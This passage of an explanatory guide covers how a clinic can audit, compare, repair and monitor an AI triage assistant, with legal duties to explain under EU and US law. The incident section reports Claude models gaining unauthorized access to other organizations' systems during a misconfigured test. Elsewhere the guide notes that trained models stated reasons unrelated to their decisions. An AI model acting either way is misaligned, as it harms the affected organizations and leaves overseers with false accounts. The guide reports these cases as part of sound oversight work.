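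A clinic can treat a developer's internal evidence as a reason to ask questions, but not as a substitute for its own tests, because a search for blackmail and sabotage doesn't measure how often a model misses a heart attack.

### Legal duties to explain

The EU's AI Act imposes special duties on high-risk systems, including those for credit scoring, hiring and the triage of emergency patients. A lawyer would need to determine whether a tool that sorts portal messages counts as emergency triage.

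**Article 13** requires the provider of such a system to give the organizations that use it enough information to interpret its output. The provider's instructions must cover accuracy, known limitations and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups. Labelled tests, calibration results and input edits with a paraphrase baseline provide much of this information. A clinic that builds its own assistant on an open model may count as the provider.

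**Article 14** requires human oversight by people who can understand the system's limits, avoid trusting it too readily, and override it. A confidence score or probe alarm can direct a nurse's attention, but Orgad and colleagues cite earlier research in which explanations did not reliably improve people's performance. Before showing nurses a score or a highlighted word, the clinic should therefore check whether it helps them catch more wrong labels.

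**Article 86** gives people a right to an explanation when an organization uses a high-risk system's output to make a decision about them. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Ordinary records show the system's role, such as the label, the time and the name of the nurse who confirmed the label. Edits to the patient's message can show which parts the label depended on, though the nurse may have had other reasons for confirming it. None of the three articles requires anyone to examine activations.

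The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for Articles 13, 14 and 86. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk requirements in its Digital Omnibus package, and in May 2026 the Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed on new dates. Articles 13 and 14 would apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as credit scoring and emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 86 is outside the delayed chapter, but the rules that define a high-risk system are inside it, so it is less clear when Article 86 will take practical effect. An operator should confirm the dates in the current consolidated text.

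The EU's data protection law, which has applied since May 2018, restricts fully automated decisions with significant effects and gives people the right to have a human intervene. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about an automated credit check, that people can also demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell them how far different data would have changed the result, which practitioners can measure by editing the input.

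Since the 1970s, US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit, with no exception for complicated models. Under Regulation B, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant, and a refused applicant is entitled to the specific principal reasons. The reasons must be ones the lender actually considered, and saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough.

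Choosing the wrong attribution method could make such a notice false. Suppose a model refuses an applicant for low income and high debts, when either would have been enough. Leave-one-out gives both a score of zero, as it did for chest pain and low blood pressure, so a notice based on it would omit both reasons. Shapley values, or a test of all four combinations, would reveal both. Asking the model for its reasons is riskier still, because it can state reasons that have nothing to do with its decision, as Zhong and colleagues' specially trained models did.

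A lender can avoid most of this difficulty by having the language model extract figures from documents and leaving the decision to a fixed-rule scorecard, whose reasons anyone can check. Orgad and colleagues describe a similar design in medicine that combined GPT-4 with rule-based systems to extract clinical data. Its results were easy enough to audit that radiologists could use them with confidence.

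### Searching the records after an incident

An investigator must first find the relevant cases, and internal methods don't help if the records are incomplete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfigured test had connected them to the internet.

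Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The AI agent it used to search for transcripts with possible internet access missed some. A fourth incident was discovered in August, while staff were assembling transcripts for METR. It dated from January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6, but Anthropic did not know about it when it published that model's system card in February.

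Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first stage that needed little compute looked for signs such as public IP addresses and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9 percent, for Claude to review. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. A clinic that has mislabelled one emergency can do the same by searching all its past messages for similar symptoms and having clinicians read the matches labelled "not urgent".

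Internal methods can help once the investigator suspects a cause. During training, Opus 4.6 repeatedly derived 24 as the answer to a geometry problem and then answered 48. Anthropic traced this answer to a feature for saying "48" that was already active while the model was reading the problem, and the activation oracle described 48 as the standard answer. This suggested that the model had memorized the wrong answer. The training records supported this explanation, since they showed that training had mistakenly rewarded 48.

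### Replacing a model with API access only

Suppose the clinic rents GPT-5, has to replace it before the December shutdown, and is considering a newer model that returns only text. The clinic should first save GPT-5's answers to a large set of messages, because it can't get any more after the shutdown.

It runs both models on 10,000 recent messages, and they disagree on 400. Clinicians read those 400 without knowing which model gave which label. They can skip the rest for now, because messages on which the models agree can't show which model is better. Of the 400 messages, 14 turn out to be urgent. The new model caught ten of these, and the old model caught the other four. Two equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven 18 percent of the time, so even 10,000 messages aren't enough to establish which model is better at catching urgent ones.

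The clinic therefore adds 400 past emergencies, which it finds by searching for replies in which a clinician sent the patient to the emergency department. This time the new model catches 30 that the old one missed and misses 12 that the old one caught, a difference that would rarely happen by chance (p = 0.008). The net gain is 18 of 400, or 4.5 percentage points, which means catching about two more emergencies in 10,000 messages that contain 50. The new model also flags 116 more of the recent messages than the old one, so nurses would read roughly 50 extra messages for each extra emergency caught.

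Most clinics would probably accept that trade. But the past emergencies are a biased sample, because they include only those a clinician recognized from the message. The sample leaves out patients who gave up waiting and called an ambulance, unless the clinic adds hospital records. The clinicians also need to read a random sample of messages that both models labelled "not urgent", because the comparison can't reveal emergencies that both missed.

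The clinic can't keep its old confidence threshold for the new model, because two models can use the same scale as differently as GPT-5.6-sol and Fable 5 did. Until it has enough labeled examples to set a new threshold, it can send nurses the cases that the model marks "not urgent" with the lowest confidence. It should also repeat the gender audit, with its paraphrase baseline, on the new model.

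Access to the weights would add little here, because the clinic can directly measure how many emergencies each model catches.

### Repairing a missed emergency with open weights

Suppose the clinic runs an open model, and a patient writes, "My jaw has ached since breakfast and I can't stop sweating. Probably just the new pillow." The patient is having a heart attack, but the assistant labels the message "not urgent", and the patient waits two days for a reply.

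The clinic reruns the saved message 20 times with the same prompt and settings and gets "not urgent" 19 times, so the label wasn't a random slip. The label becomes "urgent" in 18 of 20 runs when the clinic deletes the sentence about the pillow, and in 17 of 20 when it replaces that sentence with "I have also changed my address". The label evidently depends on the patient's harmless explanation, not just on the presence of a second sentence.

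One message doesn't justify changing the system, so the clinic takes messages from 200 past emergencies and adds a sentence to each that gives a harmless explanation for the symptoms. The assistant catches 142 of the emergencies, compared with 168 when the added sentence is neutral. The fault isn't limited to one message, and it matters because frightened patients often play down their symptoms.

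The clinic could have done everything so far through an API. With open weights, it can also run its emergency probe on the 58 messages that the assistant missed. If the probe flags 41 of them, an alarm based on it would catch most of these errors. If it flags five, the probe misses most of the same messages as the assistant, and the clinic needs another safeguard. Neither result shows how the assistant produces its labels.

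To fix the problem, the clinic first adds an instruction to the prompt to judge the symptoms and disregard the patient's guess about the cause. It tests this on 200 other emergencies in which the patient offers a harmless explanation. The model catches 140 with the old prompt and 162 with the new one. On 2,000 ordinary messages, false alarms rise from 200 to 230. The clinic might adopt the new prompt and use the probe alarm to catch some of the emergencies the model still misses. It would try steering only after these steps, if at all.

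If the patient's family asks what happened, the clinic can say that the assistant's label changed when staff removed the remark about the pillow, and that nobody read the message for two days. The clinic has no evidence that the assistant believed the pillow was to blame.

### When findings expire

All of these results describe one model, one prompt and one group of patients. Orgad and colleagues propose *generalization* as one criterion, meaning that a finding still holds when the setting changes, without anyone having to rediscover it. Operators can assume this of few of the findings they collect.

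| Change | What may no longer hold | What to retest before relying on it |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Thresholds, flip rates, probes and feature descriptions | All behavioral tests on the saved cases; train new probes and use an SAE made for the new model |
| Fine-tuning | Calibration, probes, SAE features and behavior outside the task | Labelled cases, refusals and other side effects; the old probe on new activations |
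| New prompt or answer format | Confidence thresholds, flip rates and probes, above all at the last token | Cases near the threshold; probe scores for the same messages under both prompts |
| Different users or topics | Precision, calibration and the shortcuts a probe relies on | A new labelled sample from the new group, including its languages |

A new model version affects more findings than any other change. A probe trained on the old version will still score each message, but the operator can't tell from the score that it has become meaningless. An SAE's reconstructions usually get worse on activations unlike those it was trained on, so a rise in reconstruction error can alert the operator to the problem.

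Fine-tuning changes the model less, but it can still make a well-calibrated model overconfident and leave a published SAE without features for what the model has newly learned.

Operators are most likely to overlook a changed prompt because it feels like a small edit. In the study by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, one model gained about 15 percentage points on patients' messages when the answer options were reordered. Anthropic warns that safety test results can also depend on whether questions are multiple-choice and how the options are arranged, according to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. The company recommends documenting the test configuration so that others can reproduce the result.

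New users can invalidate a finding even if the model and prompt stay the same. If the clinic takes over a practice whose patients write in French, feature descriptions checked only in English may be wrong for their messages. If it starts accepting messages from healthy students, a larger share of its alarms will be false.

The clinic can plan for the first three changes, but patients change without notice, and a provider may alter a rented model without announcing it. It therefore needs some tests that run on a schedule:

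- **Every day**, run a fixed set of 200 messages and compare the labels with the previous day's. If about two labels normally change, nine changes are a reason to investigate. Where the provider offers a fixed version of the model, the clinic should use it.
- **Every week**, count the alarms. A probe that normally flags 2 percent of 1,000 messages raises about 20 alarms a week, give or take four or five. A week with 35 suggests that the messages or the system have changed.
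- **Every month**, have clinicians label a random sample of messages, including some that the assistant confidently labelled "not urgent". The first two tests need no new labels, but they can't show whether the assistant is missing more emergencies.
- **Every time a serious error occurs**, add the message to the saved cases, so that the next model or prompt has to pass it.

The monthly sample will usually be too small to measure how often the assistant misses emergencies, for the same reason that 10,000 messages couldn't settle the choice between two models. The clinic can combine several months of labels, but only from months in which the model, prompt and patients stayed the same. It should therefore store each threshold, probe and feature description with the model version, the exact prompt, and the dates and source of the messages used to produce it.
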